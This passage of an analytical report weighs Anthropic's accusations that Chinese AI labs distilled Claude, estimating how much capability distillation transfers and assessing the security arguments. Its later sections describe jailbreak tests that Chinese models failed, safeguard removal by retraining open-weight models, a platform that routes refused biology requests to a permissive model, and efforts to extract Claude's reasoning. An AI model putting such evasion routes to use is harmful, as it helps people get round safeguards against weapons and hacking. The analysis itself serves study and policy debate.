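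Much of that text is on the public web. People publish their conversations with Claude, and Anthropic publishes the instructions it gives Claude in its own app, which include Claude's name and maker. Claude Code adds a line crediting Claude to many of the changes it makes to software, and programmers upload that software to public sites. Developers that collect web pages for training will pick up all of this without querying Claude. They may also use collections of Claude's answers that other people have put online. This raises a question about permission but does not involve the false accounts that Anthropic complains of.

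American models also misidentify themselves. In December 2023, when users asked Google's Gemini Pro in Chinese what it was, it answered that it was Wenxin, a model made by the Chinese company Baidu. Few people concluded that Google had distilled Baidu's model. A simpler explanation was that Gemini had been trained on Chinese web pages containing Wenxin's answers.

If Moonshot passed customers' questions to Claude, as Anthropic alleged in September, then some of the "Kimi" answers that identified the model as Claude came from Claude and are not evidence of how Moonshot trained Kimi. Moonshot releases K3's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can avoid this confusion by testing a copy they run themselves.

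A deliberate mark would be stronger evidence than a habit. Sander and colleagues (2024), at Meta, trained a student model on text containing a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. They could detect the pattern in the student with high confidence even when only 5 per cent of its training text carried it. If a lab gave suspected accounts a watermark that it used nowhere else, and the pattern later appeared in a Chinese model, it would be unlikely to have come from the public web. An outside expert could check the result without seeing any customer's conversations. Neither Anthropic's two reports nor the joint advisory includes such evidence.

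### What the accused say

The accused companies have mostly said nothing. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the February accusations. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when the paper published its article on Anthropic's accusation in June. None of the six companies in the advisory replied to requests for comment in September, according to The Next Web.

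Silence is weak evidence of guilt. A lawyer would probably advise it, since a denial could invite demands for records and an admission could help bring sanctions. But a detailed denial from Alibaba, Xiaomi, SenseTime, Zhipu or MiniMax would carry some weight, because all five are publicly traded and can be penalized for misleading investors.

The Chinese government has answered for them in general terms. In April its embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander", as PC Gamer reported. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. That complaint about American motives could be correct even if every allegation were true. The commerce ministry did at least say the charges had no basis in fact or law, but it didn't address any particular account, date or model.

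Chinese commentators have focused on distillation as a technique. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, told the Global Times that the whole industry uses it, and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" that others might climb (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). His reply does not address Anthropic's complaint about permission and concealment. He is also not a neutral observer, since Anthropic later accused his former employer.

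A specialist in intellectual property, speaking to Caixin, argued that American companies had turned to politicians instead of the civil courts because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. In an American lawsuit, the defendant could demand the records behind the accusation and question the people who had interpreted them, which isn't possible when the accusation is made in a letter to a senator.

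In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with taking data without authorisation. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it. According to Caixin Global, the signatories defended distillation as a method and wanted narrower remedies for unlawful extraction. They did not say that the accused companies were innocent, though people sometimes cite the letter as a rebuttal of Anthropic. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and has its own reasons to oppose broad restrictions.

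DeepSeek has given the most specific answer, although it came a year before the advisory and addressed suspicions about its use of OpenAI's models. In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 after outside scientists reviewed it. DeepSeek wrote that it built R1 on V3's base model, which it had trained on ordinary web pages and e-books without deliberately adding machine-written text. It acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly. Its researchers also told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying examples of reasoning from OpenAI's models.

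This reply addresses the allegation that matters most for the original R1, and offers an innocent explanation for a model that calls itself ChatGPT, but the reviewers could not inspect the training data. One of them, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told *Nature* that he could not be completely sure, but that other teams' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough to work without OpenAI's examples. DeepSeek could still have used such examples even if it did not need them. The reply is also a 2025 statement about V3 and R1, so it cannot answer Anthropic's claims about what DeepSeek did in 2026.

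The charge that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly answered customers with Claude should be among the easiest to disprove, because each company could let an auditor compare the questions it received with the requests its servers sent out. Anthropic has made this harder than necessary by not saying publicly which ten days its count of Moonshot's relayed requests covers.

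## How much capability distillation transfers

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the recent advances of the Chinese labs it had accused "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It did not say how large that part was. Measuring it would require knowing how much weaker, or how much later, the models of DeepSeek or Moonshot would have been without training on answers from Claude or GPT. Counts of exchanges can't establish this, because a developer may gain little from millions of answers or a great deal from a thousand.

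### What the student sees

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and then it picks one. A developer that owns the teacher can read all these probabilities and train the student to match them. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the positions in a text:

D = Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | cₜ) × log [ p(v | cₜ) / q(v | cₜ) ]

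Here t is a position in the text, and the context cₜ is the question plus everything the teacher has written before that position. The letter v stands for each token in the vocabulary in turn, p is the teacher's probability, and q is the student's. D is zero when the two models agree at every position. Training reduces D by changing the student's weights, and therefore q.

A developer that buys answers from Claude gets the text without the probabilities. Training then minimises the negative log-likelihood of that text:

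N = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | cₜ)

The new symbol, yₜ, is the token the teacher generated at position t. N falls as the student gives that token a higher probability.

Suppose the teacher has written "an hour after 14:40 is", and each possible continuation is one token. The teacher gives "15:40" a probability of 90 per cent, "3:40" 8 per cent and everything else together 2 per cent. The student gives them 60, 10 and 30 per cent. If the student is trained on the full probabilities, this position adds 0.29 to D, and the student learns that "3:40" is a reasonable second choice and that almost everything else is wrong. If it is trained on the text alone, its only target is "15:40", the token the teacher wrote. The position then adds 0.51 to N, and training pushes the student towards giving "15:40" 100 per cent rather than 90.

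A developer could estimate the missing probabilities by asking the teacher the same question many times. Averaged over everything the teacher might write, N equals D plus the teacher's own uncertainty, which does not depend on the student. Both methods would therefore lead to the same student if answers were unlimited, but when they are limited, the developer that has only text needs more of it to match the teacher as closely.

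Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, responded to Anthropic's February accusations in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He wrote that distillation in the original, technical sense is impossible through a commercial API, and that "synthetic data" is a better name for what the Chinese labs were collecting.

Large students may lose little when they can't match the teacher's distribution. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), matching it raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's score on a set of olympiad problems by 4.3 points and a 1.7-billion-parameter model's by 2.6. A 4-billion-parameter model gained nothing and an 8-billion-parameter model lost a point, although both improved slightly at coding.

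Text from a teacher also covers only the situations the teacher got into. A student that makes an early mistake has to carry on from a context unlike any in its training. The remedy is to let the student make its own attempts and have the teacher correct them. Alibaba described trying this in its 2025 report on Qwen3, with its own larger models as teachers. An 8-billion-parameter student scored 55.0 per cent on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, after learning from the teachers' text, and 74.4 per cent after the teachers' probabilities were also used to correct its own attempts.

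Someone who pays for access to Claude cannot do this and can only ask it for advice or a grade. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model learned to consult a closed model during long tasks, and the researchers then tested it without the adviser. It scored 59.8 when trained with the full method and 55.4 when trained simply to imitate the adviser's replies. A student that learned only from its own successful attempts scored 52.1, so the adviser added between three and eight points in this experiment.

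### Reasoning traces and bare answers

A student model can learn much more from a reasoning trace than from a final answer. An answer such as "16:15" is only a few tokens long. A trace gives the student a procedure it can reuse, broken into steps that even a weak model can nearly manage, and training corrects the student on every token of every step.

In 2023, Microsoft researchers trained Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, on about five million answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4. They collected explanations rather than plain replies. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna, an earlier model of the same size trained on ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

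In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compared training on final answers with training on worked solutions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta on roughly 5,000 problems from each of two collections, and averaged the results of three runs. On primary-school word problems, the model scored 0.8 per cent before this training, 3.4 per cent after training on questions and final answers, and 53.6 per cent after training on worked solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Solutions from GPT and Gemini models did about as well as Claude's.

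The result is less dramatic than it looks, because Meta's own finished version of the same model solves about 78 per cent of these problems. The base model must already have been able to do most of the arithmetic, and Claude's solutions largely taught it to write out its working. On harder competition problems, where writing out the working is not enough, the student scored 11.3 per cent after training on final answers alone and 16.3 per cent after training on Claude's solutions.

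Reasoning traces also help train models that carry out tasks, such as using websites. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student model completed 41.5 per cent of its test tasks on websites when its training data included the teacher's reasoning, and 33.6 per cent when the researchers removed it. Cutting off each passage of reasoning at 250 characters lowered the rate further, to 26.8 per cent, perhaps because the student learned to stop reasoning mid-sentence.

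Reasoning traces do not always teach a student model more than finished answers do. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) found that traces taught students to summarise court opinions no better than finished summaries did, and that the benefit of extra examples soon levelled off. A good summary shows most of what the student has to learn, while a proof or a fix to a large program often does not.

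Chinese developers evidently think reasoning traces are worth a lot of effort. Anthropic says one of them sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to extract its reasoning, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

### What the student has to bring

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged the results about as good as ChatGPT, but on tasks that the data hardly covered, the models were little better than before the training. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more from a better base model, the model produced by pretraining, which is the long first stage of training on trillions of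 tokens of text.

DeepSeek got a more encouraging result in January 2025 when it distilled R1's reasoning into several smaller models. It used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned the smaller models by continuing their training on those examples. The smaller models had no reinforcement learning of their own. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares the versions built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). GPQA is a test of graduate-level science questions.

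| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

All four students learned from the same examples, so the differences between them come from the models DeepSeek started with. More data does not necessarily make up for a weak starting model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) found that a 1.7-billion-parameter student stayed below its teacher even when researchers varied the number of examples, the mixture or the length of training, while a 4-billion-parameter student surpassed the teacher.

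A strong base model can improve substantially from a few examples. In the s1 experiment (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 questions, collected reasoning traces for them from one of Google's Gemini models, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the results. Its score on AIME rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent. A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, so they seem to have taught the model to work longer and check itself while using mathematics it had learned in pretraining. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) notes that such small, hand-picked sets mainly improve mathematics and coding, and reports further gains from larger and more varied sets.

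The main alternative to distillation is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek compared the two methods on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. A long run of reinforcement learning alone brought the model to 47.0 per cent on AIME, while distillation from R1 brought it to 72.6 per cent.

A larger model depended less on a teacher. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to the base model of V3, which has 671 billion parameters in total, without first giving it any reasoning traces, and its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, treats this as proof that Chinese labs can do without American traces. It argues that distilled data gives a model a "cold start", enough initial success for reinforcement learning to build on, and that the larger improvements then come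 from the model's own attempts. The author adds that Zyphra also distils other companies' models, because it is much cheaper than paying human experts.

The disagreement depends partly on whether reinforcement learning can create new ways of reasoning or only make a model use its existing ones more reliably. *NaturalThoughts* takes the second view, citing work by Yue and colleagues, and argues that a teacher's traces can supply methods the student would not have found. If that is right, a developer without a teacher would need another source of those methods, such as human experts or better pretraining data.

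In either case, the distiller still has to do its own reinforcement learning. The student must learn from its own attempts, which the distiller cannot buy from Anthropic, and generating them takes most of the computing power, as Lambert points out. The distiller can use Claude to write the problems or grade the attempts, but none of the experiments above measures how much that helps.

The experiments are a poor guide to what Moonshot or Alibaba gained, because most of the student models were small and several had not been trained to reason step by step. A developer that already has a large reasoning model starts with a much stronger student, and probably gains most where that model is still weak.

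### What Anthropic found in its own research

Anthropic wrote in its September report that, in its own research, distillation could "deliver significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks with fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers had harvested. It has not published the data, and the report doesn't include the student model's identity, the number of exchanges, the tests or the scores.

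The statement is easy to believe, since s1 produced a large improvement with a thousand examples, but it is hard to know what follows from it without the details. A weak student would improve with almost any competent teacher, including the open-weight models that anyone can download and query without a false account. The value of Claude's answers to Moonshot depends on how much more they improve its next model than the best data Moonshot could produce itself.

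### How much text the exchanges contain

Anthropic counts exchanges, while developers measure training data in tokens. The conversion depends on the average length of an exchange, which Anthropic hasn't disclosed. At 2,000 tokens each, the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would total 0.3 trillion tokens. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the February campaigns, and the same assumption would put Alibaba's total at 1.5 to 3.8 trillion.

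The table uses the lower range, 2,000 to 10,000 tokens per exchange, and compares the results with training sets of known or estimated size. Olmo 3 is an open model from Ai2.

| Collection | Tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges (February figures) | 0.3 to 1.5 billion |
| Examples DeepSeek prepared with R1 for fine-tuning | About 4 to 6.4 billion |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | 20 billion |
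| DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges (14 days in July) | 24 to 121 billion |
| Alibaba's 151 million exchanges (May to July) | 302 billion to 1.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek V3's pretraining data | 14.8 trillion |
| Qwen3's pretraining data | About 36 trillion |

Alibaba's exchanges would equal 1 to 4 per cent of the text on which it pretrained Qwen3, and would be 15 to 75 times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. That is far too little text to have given Qwen its general knowledge, but more than enough for the later stage of training in which a model learns to reason and use tools.

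The usable amount must be smaller, because long sessions repeat the same text many times, some requests had nothing to do with training data, and developers discard poor answers. Even if only a tenth of Alibaba's tokens were fit for training, 30 to 150 billion would remain, more than Olmo 3 used for fine-tuning.

Zhipu's 3.4 million exchanges would come to between 7 and 34 billion tokens. That is consistent with the US agencies' advisory, which accuses the company of extracting "billions of tokens" from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, according to The Next Web. However, many other totals would also fit that phrase.

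By the February figures, however, DeepSeek had only 150,000 exchanges with Claude. They came to 0.3 to 1.5 billion tokens, which is at most a ten-thousandth of V3's pretraining data and less than the dataset DeepSeek had made with R1. Lambert thought their effect on DeepSeek's next model would be "negligible". His view is compatible with the s1 result, even though Muennighoff and colleagues used only 1,000 examples, because their student model had never learned to write long chains of reasoning, while DeepSeek had already built R1. DeepSeek had also spent part of its exchanges on grading and on answers to politically sensitive questions.

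Lambert's verdict is also dated. If Anthropic's September figures are right, DeepSeek made 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as in the entire period covered by the February count. That is enough to matter if DeepSeek used them well.

Larger totals have led to some loose claims. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, used Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens for the February campaigns. It argued that even divided among the three companies, this would exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". An equal third would be 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that CNAS gives for that set, or about one order of magnitude. The exchanges were also split very unequally, with DeepSeek making about 1 per cent of them.

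### How far Chinese models depend on it

The strongest claims about distillation's importance come from people who study China as a rival. The US agencies call it the core of the six accused companies' strategy. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviews Chinese papers that describe the technique and calls it essential to the rise of Chinese models. Those Chinese papers are good evidence that Chinese researchers use distillation and take it seriously, but they can't show how good the country's models would be without it. American researchers have also published many papers on distillation.

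CNAS argues more carefully that the accused firms are competent and work in a fiercely competitive market, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for them to run such campaigns without a return. They probably do get a return, but Claude's answers are cheap compared with chips or experts, especially at a proxy service's prices, so they could be worth buying without being essential.

CNAS also points to China's shortage of companies like those that sell expert-written training data to American labs. Kevin Xu, an investor who visited leading Chinese labs in 2026, describes the same shortage in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*. One team told him it had tried Chinese data vendors and found the quality too poor. But unlike CNAS, he expects that losing access to Claude would be a "temporary setback", because a data industry needs little capital or secret technology and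 China could build one. Both may be right, because a developer can depend heavily on a supplier that it could replace in a year or two.

Xu also predicted that independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax would depend on distillation most because they were short of data, while labs inside large technology groups could draw on their parents' businesses. Within days of his publishing this in mid-June 2026, news broke that Anthropic had accused Alibaba, one of China's largest technology groups, of the biggest distillation campaign it had ever detected. Alibaba has plenty of data about shoppers, but such data is much less useful than worked solutions for teaching a model to solve programming problems.

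Lambert is the best-known advocate of the view that distillation has a modest effect. In February he accepted that the exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of their training, but he did not consider distillation crucial to those stages. He thinks its share is shrinking. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written after Kimi K3's release, he describes distilled data as the start of a long process of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning. It helps most when a developer enters a field where its own models are weak, such as research-level physics. He also thought Fable arrived too late to affect K3, which conflicts with the agencies' claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable's output to train it.

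Lambert also argues that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, which weakens the case for Claude's importance in particular. The builders of Olmo and of OpenThoughts, an open collection of reasoning data, have struggled to improve their results by switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller model often works better. If so, a Chinese developer that lost access to Claude might be set back less than the capability gap between Claude and its next-best teacher suggests.

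Lambert also has a stake in the debate, since he builds open models at an institute that relies on distillation. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he warned that hasty laws against distillation would harm American academics and small companies. But his technical points are specific enough for other researchers to check. He adds that modern training makes it hard to tell how much of a model's capability came from distillation. For example, a developer may use GPT's answers to train a small model that cleans documents, use that model to prepare a large collection, and then train a new model on the collection.

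Epoch AI comes closest to quantifying the effect, with a weak guess that distillation can make a developer several times more efficient in its use of computing power across a broad range of skills. The saving can be much larger on particular tests, reaching a factor of a hundred or more on one set of mathematics problems. The evidence for the broader guess is thin. It includes Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size while training on one-sixth as many tokens, but Olmo 3's training also involved improvements other than distillation.

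In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and Epoch AI doubts that distillation can close a tenfold gap. But distillation could still greatly reduce how far Chinese models trail American ones. Suppose it lets a Chinese developer use a third of the computing power it would otherwise need. If better methods cut the cost of a given level of performance fourfold a year, as Amodei said in 2025, the developer would otherwise have to wait about nine and a half months for the same saving. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. On these assumptions, the gap would be more than twice as long without distillation.

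That is probably near the upper end of what the evidence supports, because it applies the saving to the whole cost of developing a model and assumes that a developer without Claude would do nothing to compensate. But even half of that delay would justify the words "in significant part", though not "the core" if that means that the companies' own research and computing power are secondary.

Several observations count against the stronger view. The White House wrote in its April memo that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. If a student model surpasses its teachers, its developer must have added something, through pretraining, reinforcement learning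 or combining several teachers.

The labs that used Claude most are also not clearly the strongest. In the February figures, MiniMax had more than 80 times as many exchanges with Claude as the better-known DeepSeek. In the September figures, Alibaba had over six times as many as Moonshot and over 40 times as many as Zhipu. Yet Lambert names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as the models a newcomer would have to match. If each exchange added a fixed amount of ability, Alibaba should be far ahead of both labs.

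This comparison is weak, though. Anthropic measured the companies over different periods and counted only exchanges with Claude, so a company that rarely used Claude may have relied on GPT instead. A lab that has fallen behind also has more reason to distil. Since training on a thousand good traces can improve a model so much, the choice of questions may matter more than the number of exchanges.

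### ByteDance as a comparison

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may serve as a rough control group. In 2023 its founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade its researchers to distil rivals' models and accepted that progress would be slower, according to Stan (2026) in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, citing The Information. Models from several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused of distillation have since overtaken ByteDance's. ByteDance is much richer than those companies, so its lag is some evidence that distillation helps.

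Other evidence suggests that the ban had an effect. ByteDance's Doubao gave almost no suspicious answers when Lee and colleagues tested models for signs of distillation. Anthropic and the US agencies have not accused ByteDance either. The lack of an accusation is weak evidence by itself, because they haven't accused Tencent or Baidu, and nobody has reported a similar ban at those companies.

ByteDance alone is a poor control group because it differs from Moonshot in size, management, products and choice of research, any of which could explain its slower progress. Outsiders do not know how strictly ByteDance enforced its ban, or whether the ban covered open-weight models and purchased data. Its web data would also have contained other models' answers, regardless of its founder's decision.

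A developer may have distilled its rivals' models and still have used its chips inefficiently. Epoch AI guesses that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 are weak for the amount of computing power that went into them, yet Elon Musk, asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly". Epoch makes the same guess about ByteDance's Doubao Pro. That is what one would expect if distillation saves computing power and ByteDance did not distill, but the xAI example shows that such evidence can easily mislead.

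### What would settle it

The direct test is to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the results. CNAS describes this test but says outside analysts cannot run it, because they would need a Chinese developer's model, its private training data and the answers the developer had collected from several American labs. The training could also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

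Comparing existing models is a poor substitute for that experiment. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming tests than on abstract puzzles. This could be because programming skill is easier to distil, but CNAS notes that it could also be because Chinese developers focused their limited computing power on the skills that customers pay for.

A smaller experiment would answer much of the question. Since distillation mostly affects the later stages of training, researchers could start from an open-weight Chinese base model and repeat only those stages. One copy would learn from Claude's reasoning, another from the same number of examples by the best open-weight teacher, and a third from its own successful attempts. All three would then get identical reinforcement learning. Comparing the first two copies would show how much more Claude's reasoning helps than data anyone can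 obtain legally, and comparing them with the third would show how much learning from a teacher helps. If reinforcement learning removed most of the differences, the Zyphra researcher would be right that the effect has been "oversold".

Anthropic is unusually well placed to run this experiment because it can generate the kinds of answers that the Chinese developers harvested and knows which questions they asked. It could publish the scores without releasing customers' data or revealing how it detects distillation. At the least, it could name the student model and publish the number of exchanges and the test results behind the gains it says it has already found.

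The accused companies could answer the question more directly. Developers routinely train small versions of a model with and without a dataset to decide whether to use it. Alibaba or Moonshot would probably have such results for any data it used at scale, including any from Claude, but publishing the Claude results would mean admitting that it had collected the data.

The gap between open-weight and closed models may provide a rougher test. Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data to harvest, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). By Epoch AI's measure, the most capable open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. If the safeguards work and Chinese developers depend heavily on Claude, that gap should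 widen during 2027, particularly in programming and long agentic tasks. However, a shortage of chips could also widen it, and developers could keep it from widening by switching to GPT or open-weight models as teachers.

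## The national-security argument: safeguards and chip controls

In February 2026 Anthropic gave two reasons to treat distillation as a security problem and not just a threat to its sales. The first is that models trained on Claude's answers without permission are unlikely to keep its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. The second is that distillation undermines export controls on advanced chips.

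### The safeguards argument

The first argument has three premises:

1. Distillation gives a student model skills that can do serious harm, such as attacking computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. The student does not pick up the teacher's refusals along with those skills.
3. The student's developer may publish its weights, or China's army, police and intelligence services may use it.

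Anthropic's earliest evidence supported the second premise but not the first. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of its questions about making biological weapons, even openly malicious ones, but had shown no skills that bore directly on national security. A model without safeguards adds little danger if its answers are no better than what an attacker could easily find elsewhere.

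Chinese models have since become much better at hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Zhipu model, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack using each flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent.

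*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench but never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result. The best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. K3 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no defenders.

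By September the gap may have narrowed further. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites an unnamed American frontier developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes a less alarming result from the security firm Irregular. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models. Both findings could be right, because building an exploit is only one part of an attack.

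It is unknown how much of this skill came from distillation. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic claimed in its June letter to the Senate that campaigns like Alibaba's would help Chinese companies reach "Mythos Preview-level" cyber capabilities sooner. The best evidence for this claim is about Zhipu rather than Alibaba. If Anthropic's September account is right, Zhipu sought this skill when it collected another American model's solutions to hacking exercises before releasing GLM-5.3. But software can check such solutions, so Zhipu could also have made progress through its own reinforcement learning.

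In September, Anthropic made the broader claim that, in its own research, a distilled model could help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the harvested exchanges contained little about either subject. Anthropic attributes this to the student model acquiring general reasoning ability, which it can apply to any topic. This is plausible because a large model's pretraining already covers a great deal of biology and computer science, and better reasoning would help it use that material.

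If the claim is correct, filters on dangerous subjects protect less than they appear to. Zhipu gave up on extracting hacking skills from Fable because of the model's safeguards, but it might have gained some of those skills by asking about mathematics and ordinary programming. But Anthropic has not published the experiment, and "can help achieve" could describe a large effect or a tiny one. Better reasoning from any other source, such as an open-weight teacher model, should also improve hacking skills.

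### What safety tests of Chinese models found

Outside testers have repeatedly found weak safeguards in Chinese models. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek's R1 with 50 common jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. That September, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared a later version of R1 with American models. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek V4 Pro with requests about weapons of mass destruction, hacking and terrorism.

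| Model | Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 common jailbreaks | Blocked none; other leading models blocked at least some | Fortune |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak | Answered 94%; American models answered 8% | NIST |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Attacks needing little skill | Safeguards failed 98 to 100% of the time | Struppek and colleagues |
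| GLM-5.2 | 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most, even with a jailbreak | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 10 exploit-building tasks | Refused none | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Sensitive biology questions | Answered more than American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Exploit-building and a simulated network attack | Safeguards did not prevent either | UK AISI and CAISI |

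The results for GLM-5.2 show why a single refusal rate can mislead. The model usually refused requests that stated a criminal purpose, but it would build an exploit when the request didn't state such a purpose. Defenders also build exploits to test their own systems, so a model that refused all such work would be less useful to them. On its own best models, Anthropic heavily filters this work for the general public.

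### Whether distillation is to blame

These tests show that several Chinese models have weak safeguards, but they do not show that distillation weakened them. In the later stages of training, developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by rewarding it for declining them. A distiller who asks Claude thousands of programming questions will collect very few refusals and will probably throw those away, so the model trained on those answers learns little about refusing. Some of Claude's safeguards are separate filters on Anthropic's servers, which a model cannot learn by imitating Claude's answers.

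Anthropic is right that its safeguards do not transfer through distillation, but this would also be true if it had permitted the distillation. A developer that wants its model to refuse dangerous requests has to train it to do so, whether the training data came from Claude, paid experts or the developer's own models.

Two models fit Anthropic's argument poorly. DeepSeek says that the original R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning. If that is true, distillation contributed little or nothing to R1's willingness to answer questions about biological weapons. US agencies accuse Zhipu of large-scale distillation, yet CAISI found that its GLM-5.2 refused more than other Chinese models did, so developers in similar circumstances evidently make different choices.

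A developer that publishes a model's weights can still build in refusals. The four American models that NIST evaluated included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. If the American figure of 8 per cent is an average over all four, gpt-oss answered at most 32 per cent of the malicious requests, even if the other three answered none.

Chinese developers also publish less about safety. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. None had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. That suggests a lack of attention to safety or of outside pressure, either of which would remain if distillation stopped.

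Anthropic's best reply is that distillation may bring a dangerous skill forward by months without speeding up the safety work that ought to accompany it. A developer that was already careless would then acquire that skill sooner than it would have alone. The argument is stronger the more capability distillation transfers. It would help to know whether ByteDance, which reportedly bans distillation, has stronger safeguards than its rivals, but none of these tests covered its models.

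A model with weak safeguards can undo the protection that stricter models provide. In its September report, Anthropic describes a platform that gave life scientists, some of them at military institutions, covert access to American models. When Claude would have refused a biology request, the platform sent it to a more permissive model from a competitor that Anthropic does not name.

### Open release and military use

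A developer's safeguards matter much less once it publishes a model's weights. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, which the House Homeland Security Committee says costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. CAISI therefore treats its refusal tests as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. Users can retrain open-weight models from OpenAI and Meta in the same way. Most of the harm described in the third premise comes from open release, which is a separate decision from distillation.

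Criminals already use such models. In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House committees cite public reports that the hackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. These reports support the worry about open release but do not show where the model's skills came from.

Chinese developers may become less open on their own. In May, Anthropic said they seemed to be keeping their best models private, although Zhipu released GLM-5.2's weights the next month. Greater secrecy would reduce the danger from criminals but not from the Chinese state.

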